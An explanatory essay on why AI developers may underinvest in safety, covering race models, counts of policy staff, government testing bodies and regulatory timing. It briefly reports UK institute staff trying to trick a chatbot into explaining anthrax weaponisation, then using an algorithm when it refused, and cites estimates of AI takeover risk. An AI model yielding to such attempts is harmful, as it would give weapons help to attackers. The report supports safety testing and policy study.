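# Policy incentives for the safe development of advanced AI, and why governments regulate new technologies late

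## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors. Developers are the companies that train these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A developer can take more care by testing a system for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, paying researchers to study how it might go wrong, or delaying release until it understands the system better. How much care a developer takes depends partly on its convictions and partly on its incentives.

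An incentive is anything that makes one choice more or less attractive than another to whoever is choosing. Prices, lawsuits, reputation and the fear of a rival are all incentives. Governments add their own through the regulatory environment, meaning the laws, agencies, penalties, subsidies and official expectations a firm works under.

Ex ante rules apply before any harm occurs, such as the requirement that a drug company get approval before selling a medicine. Ex post rules apply afterwards, as when a court orders a manufacturer to compensate someone its product injured. Ex ante rules require officials to know in advance what adequate care looks like. Ex post rules leave that judgment to the firm, but they change its behaviour only if it expects victims to win and has the money to pay them.

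Voluntary commitments lack the penalties of binding law, so they depend on signatories keeping their word. On September 29, 2026, the five developers named above and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. The White House was considering making the accord a binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

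### The case for intervention

Safety work takes money and time. Much of the expense is computing power, because chips running safety experiments cannot serve customers or train the next model at the same time. In his baseline scenario, Gan assumes that a developer at full speed puts half its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety. Some safety work pays for itself. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so no law is needed to make firms do it. The dispute is over safety work that protects people but brings in no revenue.

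A firm will pay for protection against harm it would suffer itself. But much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. A developer considering another month of testing compares the cost of that month with its own expected losses. It cannot lose more than it owns, so it leaves any damage beyond that amount out of the comparison. A firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof.

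In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Chakravorti complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that risks to the public got little space by comparison. The imbalance illustrates whose losses a company has to account for. It is not evidence of bad faith, since the form exists to protect investors.

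AI development has positive externalities as well as negative ones. Developers rarely capture the full value their systems provide to other people, so one could fairly argue that the market supplies too little AI as well as too little safety. These benefits to others are a reason to want more AI, or to want it sooner, but not a reason to leave a given system untested. They do mean that a rule can leave people worse off if it adds a little safety but causes a long delay.

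The remaining premise is that competitors gain when one firm slows down. A race dynamic exists when each competitor cuts safety effort for fear of losing to another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research. A company seeking investors has reasons to make such claims. Still, a race dynamic exists if each firm acts on its fear of losing, even if that fear is mistaken.

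### A two-firm example

In an illustrative example, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A hasty firm beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. If a hasty firm wins, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100.

If both developers are careful, each has an expected payoff of 50. If only one is hasty, it can expect 80 from the prize minus 8 for the risk of disaster, or 72. The 8 is an 80 percent chance that the hasty developer wins, times a 10 percent chance of disaster if it does, times a loss of 100. Its careful rival can expect 20 minus the same 8, or 12. If both are hasty, each can expect 50 minus 10, or 40.

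| Payoffs (Firm A, Firm B) | Firm B careful | Firm B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A careful | 50, 50 | 12, 72 |
| Firm A hasty | 72, 12 | 40, 40 |

Hurrying gets a firm 72 instead of 50 if the other firm is careful, and 40 instead of 12 if the other firm hurries too. So both firms hurry and each gets 40, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that is careful while the other hurries gets 12.

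Suppose a government fines firms for haste. A firm gains 22 from haste if its rival is careful and 28 if its rival is hasty, so a fine above 28 makes care the better choice in both cases. With a fine between 22 and 28, two careful firms would stay careful, but two hasty firms would stay hasty. If inspectors catch haste only half the time, the fine has to exceed 56 to make care the better choice whatever the rival does.

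The table covers only the two firms. Even without counting harm to anyone else, they would be better off under an enforced rule, which is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for regulation it would not follow alone. Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for a rule. If the public would also lose 1,000 in the disaster, two firms that both rushed would impose an expected loss of 100 on people with no say in the matter.

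The result depends on the assumed numbers. If a hasty firm won only 55 percent of the time against a careful rival, it would earn 49.5, compared with 50 if it were careful too, so two careful firms would have no reason to change. Much of the disagreement is about this percentage, which reflects how much speed a developer gains by skimping on safety.

### What the race models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) developed a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's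 system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because cutting safety rarely decides the race when capability differs widely between teams.

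Oddly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no team knows any capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows all the capabilities. With five teams, the probabilities are 60, 67 and 67 percent.

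The reason is that a team with more information can better judge when gambling on less safety will help it win. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut precautions until the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. If each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information, though it is always safest if no team knows any team's strength, including its own.

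That seems to support secrecy, whereas many proposals would make developers disclose more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by modeling a race that unfolds over time. Two firms continuously choose their speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading system is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, and at high levels perpetual racing cannot. Restraint holds because each firm can see the other speed up and respond. If firms can hide their capabilities for a while, one can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning restraint more tempting.

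The two results differ because in Armstrong and colleagues' model each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. Developers release models repeatedly and adjust to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic model seems the better guide to disclosure policy in ordinary times. Armstrong and colleagues' warning would matter most in a final race, if one ever happened, in which a single win settled everything. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at a fixed pace that developers don't control, which leaves out the decision to underfund it.

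Gan tries to estimate the size of the problem by modelling three developers during a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without slowing anyone, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to only about 54 percent.

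The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports a 25 percent case. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest for first place closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed before the externality, and 65 percent on average over both orders. In the 25 percent case, the figures are 69 and 44 percent. These results partly follow from how Gan builds the model. At the assumed racing speed, another month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 0.083, while impatience and the externality together would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest. If developers also race for some other reason, such as underestimating the danger, the contest's estimated strength would include that effect too.

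Regulating a race does not always help. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers who imitate whichever strategy earns most. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor *s* but lose everything with probability *p*. In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets none of the prize. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

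When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, all developers would gain from safety but none chooses it, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to deter developers without regulation. Below 0.33, developers do better by taking the risk, and a rule against it reduces their benefits. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, Han and colleagues find that developers can be more cautious than is best for them, and tighter monitoring can then lower the average payoff. Adding teams widens the range in which regulation helps.

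The warning against blanket regulation is sound within limits, but the thresholds should not guide policy on advanced AI. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff to the racers. In their main model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, and in an extension it can also harm the other racers. A 30 percent chance of ruin counts as acceptable because it falls only on developers who stood to gain from the race. If outsiders bear part of the loss, unsafe development is good for everyone under a narrower range of conditions, and under none if their losses are large enough.

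### Whether customers already reward safety

One objection to this argument is that unsafe products lose customers. Businesses buy a great deal of AI, and PitchBook (2026) attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue to them. A bank or an airline will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't insult people or invent refund policies.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this mechanism in a market where one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the access fee. Each business then decides how much further safety training to pay for, and finally the businesses compete for customers. Only the businesses suffer directly when the model misbehaves. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot damages the agency's reputation by giving a customer unqualified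 legal advice.

The developer still bears part of the cost through the fee it can charge. A safer model saves each client business money on accidents, which makes access worth more, and the developer bargains for part of that saving. If an improvement saves each client 10 and the developer can extract half, the developer gains 5 per client. That gives it a reason to invest, but it will turn down any improvement that costs it 7 per client, even though each client would save 10. The clients would be willing to pay for the extra work as a group, but they don't because each bargains with the developer separately.

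Competition among the businesses, by contrast, encourages spending on safety. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which help a business take sales from its rivals. Because this gain comes mostly at rivals' expense, the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. When competition is fierce, however, it also reduces the profits that pay for safety, and total spending can fall.

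Tsoy compares several remedies, assuming perfect enforcement. Auditing finished products against a minimum standard raises safety spending if the standard is above what the market would deliver. A modest standard for the developer's model shifts safety work from the businesses to the developer without changing the total, because the businesses do correspondingly less when the developer does more. It can still save money, because the developer's work serves every client at once. Fines for accidents also raise safety spending, but both audits and fines reduce profits, and if they are too strict, businesses may refuse to adopt the model or the developer may leave the market. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer changes only the fee the businesses pay, because the developer passes the cost on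 to them.

The objection is right about failures whose damage customers notice and bear themselves, because the market then rewards safety, though imperfectly. However, Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. A business will pay more for a chatbot that does not embarrass it, but it has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else's power grid. No single customer's fee could reflect the cost of a disaster that struck everyone.

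### Rivalry between states

A government persuaded by all of this may still hesitate to regulate, because its developers also compete with foreign ones. The argument is that if a country regulates first and a rival does not, the rival's systems will arrive first, with whatever dangers they carry, and the first country will have lost its lead without becoming safer. The White House's AI action plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), opened with a statement from President Trump that it was a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

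The two-firm example partly supports this argument. Against a hasty rival, a careful player gets 12 and a hasty one gets 40, so restraint by one side alone is a poor choice. But a state loses more from a disaster than a firm does, because the outsiders whose losses a firm can ignore include the state's own citizens. If the loss from a disaster is above 375 and every other number stays the same, a country facing a careful rival does better to be careful too. Against a hasty rival, care is the better choice only if the loss is above 1,500, because that rival already creates an 8 percent chance of disaster and the country's own haste would add just 2 percentage points.

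The argument from competition therefore fully holds only when the danger is fairly small. When the danger is moderate, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, depending on what each side expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three-part pattern in their model of firms and think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their point about hidden capabilities also applies to countries, since one that can conceal its progress can break an agreement before anyone responds. They note that other researchers have considered enforcing agreements by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, which would at least not depend on trust.

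A country that is ahead can also take more precautions than the argument implies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader gives up precautions only to the extent that the runner-up is close. But a government that overestimates its country's lead could regulate so heavily that the country falls into second place.

Rules also differ in how much they slow developers down. Guarding models against theft costs money and is somewhat inconvenient, but it keeps a rival state from getting the same system for free, so a government worried about falling behind has its own reasons to require it. The argument from competition is strongest against a rule that makes developers wait several months before releasing a new model, and an agreement with the rival would be most valuable for that kind of rule.

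## How much policy work on advanced AI there is

Governments can change developers' incentives only if somebody designs the rules, persuades officials to adopt them and enforces them. People who say there is little of this work may mean that few researchers study AI policy, that few proposals are detailed enough to enact, that few people put proposals to decision-makers, or that governments employ too few people who understand the technology. The distinction matters to funders, because another research grant won't help a ministry that can't hire engineers.

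### Researchers

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that 70 organisations had 645 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety, and that 45 had 489 in non-technical work, which covers policy research, governance and advocacy. Two people who each spent half their time on AI safety counted as one full-time equivalent. His estimate for 2022 had been about 300 people in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. He found the organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, and estimated the staff at each from its website.

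The non-technical side probably did not grow fivefold in three years. McAleese dates 25 of the 45 non-technical organisations to 2022 or earlier, and those 25 employ 294 of the 489 people. Either they nearly tripled in size or the 2022 estimate missed many of their staff. The 20 newer organisations employ the other 195 people, more than a third of whom work for two public bodies, the European Commission's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute.

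Readers objected that the count was too low in some places and too high in others. An academic pointed out that it covered only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. That leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another label, and many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was using these organisations as a proxy for the whole field and said he might add a category for everyone else. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with a broad remit, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on governing advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant share at each organisation and might have guessed too high.

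McAleese's two lists seem to omit more people than they overcount. Cutting the Leverhulme Centre to a quarter of its listed size would remove 19 people. The lists give the AI Security Institute 75 people in total, but Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put its staff at more than 150 in early 2025. The non-technical list also leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the larger advocacy groups in Washington.

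Other signs point to a growing supply of researchers. The number of people who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. AI safety fellowships, most of them for research, expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants. By late 2026 the field no longer lacks people who want to do the research, though it is still far smaller than the industry it studies. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025.

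### Proposals detailed enough to enact

Researchers have proposed many ideas for governing AI, but few that a legislature could vote on as they stand. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 when its money ran out. He ranks policy work by how many steps it is from changing developers' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Lobbying for the law is one step away, drafting its text is two, and commenting on a proposal or suggesting an idea for others to draft is three.

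By this measure, most of the academic work Green-Lowe reviewed was four steps away. It sorted risks into types or compared broad approaches without recommending a specific action to any particular official. Even a specific idea can stall. Researchers can explain why governments should monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, but cloud companies don't have to cooperate until someone writes a bill and a legislature passes it.

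Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that governments already know enough to act. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that tries to persuade officials to take AI risks seriously, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. The essay's examples include DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous orders. Experts have recommended screening for years and the White House's AI action plan mentioned it, but it is still not mandatory.

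Segerie's other evidence only partly supports the argument. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, gave Anthropic the highest score, 35 percent. A company that adopted every best practice in the industry would score 59 percent. The gap between 35 and 59 comes from failing to apply known methods, and political pressure could close it. But the remaining 41 points are for things no developer was doing, and somebody may still have to work out how to do them.

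The essay also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7 percent. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to 19 percent. These estimates are one person's judgments, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are.

Several questions about enforcement remain open. One reader doubted that today's safety tests would work on systems that keep learning after release, in which case a law requiring those tests would offer little protection. Segerie accepts that the tests may fail on later systems, but replies that a government would find this out through mandatory testing and incident reports. Others think there still needs to be a way to verify that countries are keeping an agreement, while Segerie considers the basic verification methods good enough to start with.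 Yet the essay's list of useful research includes risk-modelling methods that regulators could require companies to use and audits of the danger thresholds that companies set for themselves, and a regulator would need both before it could penalise anyone with confidence.

Green-Lowe proposes beginning with rules that don't depend on such details. Before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars, a developer would have to consult someone outside the chief executive's circle, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator. That would be better than nothing, but an auditor needs a standard to check the model against, and an insurer needs some estimate of the possible loss.

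Legislators have some draft legislation to work with. The Center for AI Policy wrote model legislation for a licensing system and for smaller measures such as whistleblower protection, and US senators have introduced their own bills. But there is much less agreement on the technical standards such laws would set.

### People who put proposals to decision-makers

In 2025 Green-Lowe also compared the number of researchers and advocates working on AI governance in the United States. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to class people by job title, counting a policy analyst as a researcher, for example, and a government relations associate as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff proportionally between the two categories. He left out government employees, students, most professors and the ten people at his own group, who were about to lose their jobs.

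He counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. If he had classified all ten of his own staff as advocates, the ratio would have been about 3.1. He kept the list private because some organisations avoid being known for their work on AI risk, so his classifications are hard to check.

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of research to advocacy is backwards. He compares the field to a building site. If the site has 1,000 carpenters, it's well worth employing a surveyor, because the survey makes all of them more productive. But if it has only one carpenter, the second worker should also be a carpenter. He argues that research helps mainly by making advocates more persuasive, so it's worth little when there are few advocates to use it.

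The analogy underrates research, because a survey serves only one site, while a paper can be used by advocates in any country and by officials and developers who never meet an advocate. The analogy may also overrate additional advocates. Green-Lowe himself estimates that the average congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and advocates may compete for those minutes. A former colleague of his replies that a good meeting makes an office more interested in AI, though the colleague's only example is a congressman who spoke at one event and later attended others.

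Advocates' accounts of their meetings with policymakers are better evidence of how much policy work there is than the ratio. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums did not know that serious people consider AI a major danger. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of several parties to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Advocates have an interest in showing that their work is needed. But if one person could get that far with a national parliament, few others can have tried.

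Advocates also receive little of the money spent on AI safety. Green-Lowe's former colleague guesses that about 2.5 percent of it, or roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year, goes to direct advocacy. The guess relies partly on public grant records, which omit many private gifts, and the plausible range is 1 to 15 percent. Tax law is one reason the share is small. Americans can't deduct donations to groups that exist mainly to lobby, and many foundations can't fund such groups at all.

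Industry has far more access to officials than civil society or academics do. Of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. Google alone had ten meetings. By 2025, the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the EU's digital rules, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

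A count of meetings can't show who influenced whom. Officials writing rules for AI also have good reason to question the companies that build it, since those companies have much of the relevant knowledge. Even so, an official who hears from industry seven times as often as from civil society will know a rule's cost to developers better than its benefit to everyone else. Developers bear the cost directly, while the benefit is spread across people who mostly don't lobby. The externality that leads firms to spend too little on safety therefore also affects the advice governments receive about correcting it.

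Civil society groups don't necessarily raise the most extreme risks when they get a hearing. Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then had Anthropic's Claude check each submission for the idea rather than the word, and found that 108, or 7 percent, raised concerns about losing control of AI. Segerie looked again and found that only about ten mentioned extinction or humanity losing power permanently. Even the reader's 7 percent, which is the better measure of how many groups raise loss of control at all, is a small share.

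Attention in the US Congress is growing faster. By Segerie's count, about 40 current members have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. That is about 7 percent of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. This growth implies that the number doubles about once a year. Segerie says it doubles roughly every five and a half months, but at that rate it would have grown more than a hundredfold since early 2023.

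Some people who share these worries still doubt that more advocacy would help. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has written about how movements defeat themselves, argues that raising the alarm without concrete requests can push people into harmful responses, such as founding another AI company, with OpenAI the usual example. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that hasty action would lock in bad rules. Segerie answers that the danger is too great for inaction to be safer, so he and Ball disagree mainly about the size of the risk. Advocates can also lose access to officials, and Segerie admits that CeSIA gets into some meetings because officials see it as a source of expertise rather than a campaign.

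The fear that advocacy will make AI safety a partisan cause has a precedent. Advocates worked with the Biden administration on an executive order that required developers to report the results of safety tests. President Trump later repealed it, and one critic of Green-Lowe's argument believes the episode turned Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thinks Republican opposition is weak and blames it on the advocates' decision to work with one party. He advises advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Segerie's figures support Green-Lowe's view so far, since the 39 members of Congress counted in mid-2026 included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

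Advocates are still scarce, although political campaign groups have brought new money to the subject in the United States. The shortage is worse elsewhere. Segerie knows of perhaps five people in France who meet policymakers and journalists about these risks, and of fewer than five AI safety organisations that work with the UN even part-time. More meetings may not change many minds. Segerie cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, moved attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, and that funders are wrong to reject a group because another already does similar work. But the finding could equally mean that each extra advocate achieves little.

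### Expertise inside government

Outside researchers usually see a model only after its release. Government staff may be able to test it earlier, and in some countries they can compel a developer to hand over information. How well they can use that access depends on how many of them understand the technology.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the deepest technical team of the three main Western testing and oversight bodies. It reports more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax as a weapon, then using a custom algorithm when it refused.

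Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was also one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. In October the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the institute is joining the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move should bring its findings closer to decision-makers.

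The European Union has stronger legal powers but fewer specialists. The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Since August 2026, developers have had to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The office can also impose fines.

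Hiring has been slow. When the office opened in June 2024, the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Reaching that number took about two years. In early 2025 Voss counted around 85 staff, about 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. He wanted more than 200 on that task alone. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, including supporting European AI research and business, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The 40 or so people in the safety unit are therefore a better guide to its capacity to check advanced models than the total of 140.

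The shortage is most serious in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's body for testing advanced AI. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). McAleese put its policy staff at ten in 2025. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, $1.85 billion, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million.

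Both figures are far below the British institute's budget, which is about eight times the $10 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations, which a Republican senator asked it in June to resume, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Unpublished tests may still inform officials, but they give customers, investors and rival developers no reason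 to reward a safer model.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, because officials near the president are more likely to be heard but less free to publish findings he would dislike.

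Cybersecurity expertise has shrunk too. CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in 2026 than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported, and the administration proposed to cut its budget by another $707 million. Concern about this lack of capacity is bipartisan. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, says the government failed to foresee trends in AI such as rising energy demand because it lacked staff, a mandate and technical capacity.

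More money alone would not be enough. CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a later administration could drop or reassign them. In June, the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

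## Acting late, acting early and the value of waiting

A government that employs enough experts still has to decide when to act. Regulation is reactive if a government adopts it in response to a harm or scare, and anticipatory if it comes before the harm it addresses. A reactive rule can still be well timed. When the first harms are small and can be repaired, officials who learn from them may write a better rule than officials who guessed in advance. Regulation is premature if it comes before anyone knows enough to make it work, so that waiting would have given a better result.

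A government acted too late only if officials had an earlier chance to adopt a workable measure and what they knew at the time justified adopting it despite its drawbacks. A disaster followed by a law does not prove this. Hindsight can mislead here, because a decision's outcome depends on luck as well as on how reasonable the decision was.

### Speed, knowledge and control

One explanation for late regulation is the pacing problem, the widening gap between the speed of a technology and that of the law governing it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others under no meaningful rules.

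According to Marchant, regulation lags partly because legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states that failed to meet the existing limit on ozone pollution, although the Environmental Protection Agency had to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. The institutions are also slow. Legislatures may not return to a subject for decades, agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they issue a rule, and lawsuits take years. The appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case complained that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, a very long time in the computer industry.

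Acting late can mean leaving a rule too strict for too long. Congress was too late in correcting the Delaney Clause, a 1958 law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators thought such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contain traces of possible carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law. Congress relaxed it only in 1996, decades after scientists knew it was obsolete, and only for pesticide residues.

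Marchant argues more convincingly that law is slow than that its slowness does damage. He counts patents, journals and transistors to show that science is growing, and quotes many experts who think the law has fallen behind. This evidence doesn't measure how much harm the gap has caused. He also accepts that delay is sometimes right. In 2011 he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, because nobody knew where it was heading or even how to define it.

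David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge thought that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they do, change is slow and expensive because so much else depends on the technology. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air. By the time the effects were visible, whole economies relied on cars.

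The pacing problem is about speed, so a legislature that could act overnight would not have it. That legislature would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which is about knowledge and control, because acting quickly doesn't reveal what a new technology will do. The Delaney Clause was purely a pacing problem, since experts knew what was wrong and Congress had the power to fix it. Faster rule-making would have helped there, but it may only produce mistakes sooner when lawmakers don't know what a technology's effects will be.

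Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. If prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge believed, there would be no reason to choose the flexible design over any other. Croy answers that people usually have partial knowledge of a new technology's dangers, and can keep some easily corrected options open while they learn more.

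A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but often manageable. Governments did well when new products caused harm through familiar mechanisms. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators acted, but the chemistry of exhaust was well understood and regulators eventually cleaned the cars up. Governments also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where nobody could calculate the risks exactly but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble when a technology caused harm in a new way, when the harm depended on how people used it, or when the technology was too loosely defined to regulate as one thing.

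The article puts AI in the loosely defined group. This fits AI as a whole, but training the most advanced models looks more like nuclear power, since only a few companies do it and they have the expertise to take precautions. Control becomes harder once millions of people are using the models. The article also warns that late regulation counts as a success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

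### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that waiting is often the best response to a widening gap between technology and the law. Many people who see such a gap want to close it. The paper begins with a graph by the policy analyst Adam Thierer that shows technology moving steadily further ahead of the law. Thierer is known for defending "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show a serious danger.

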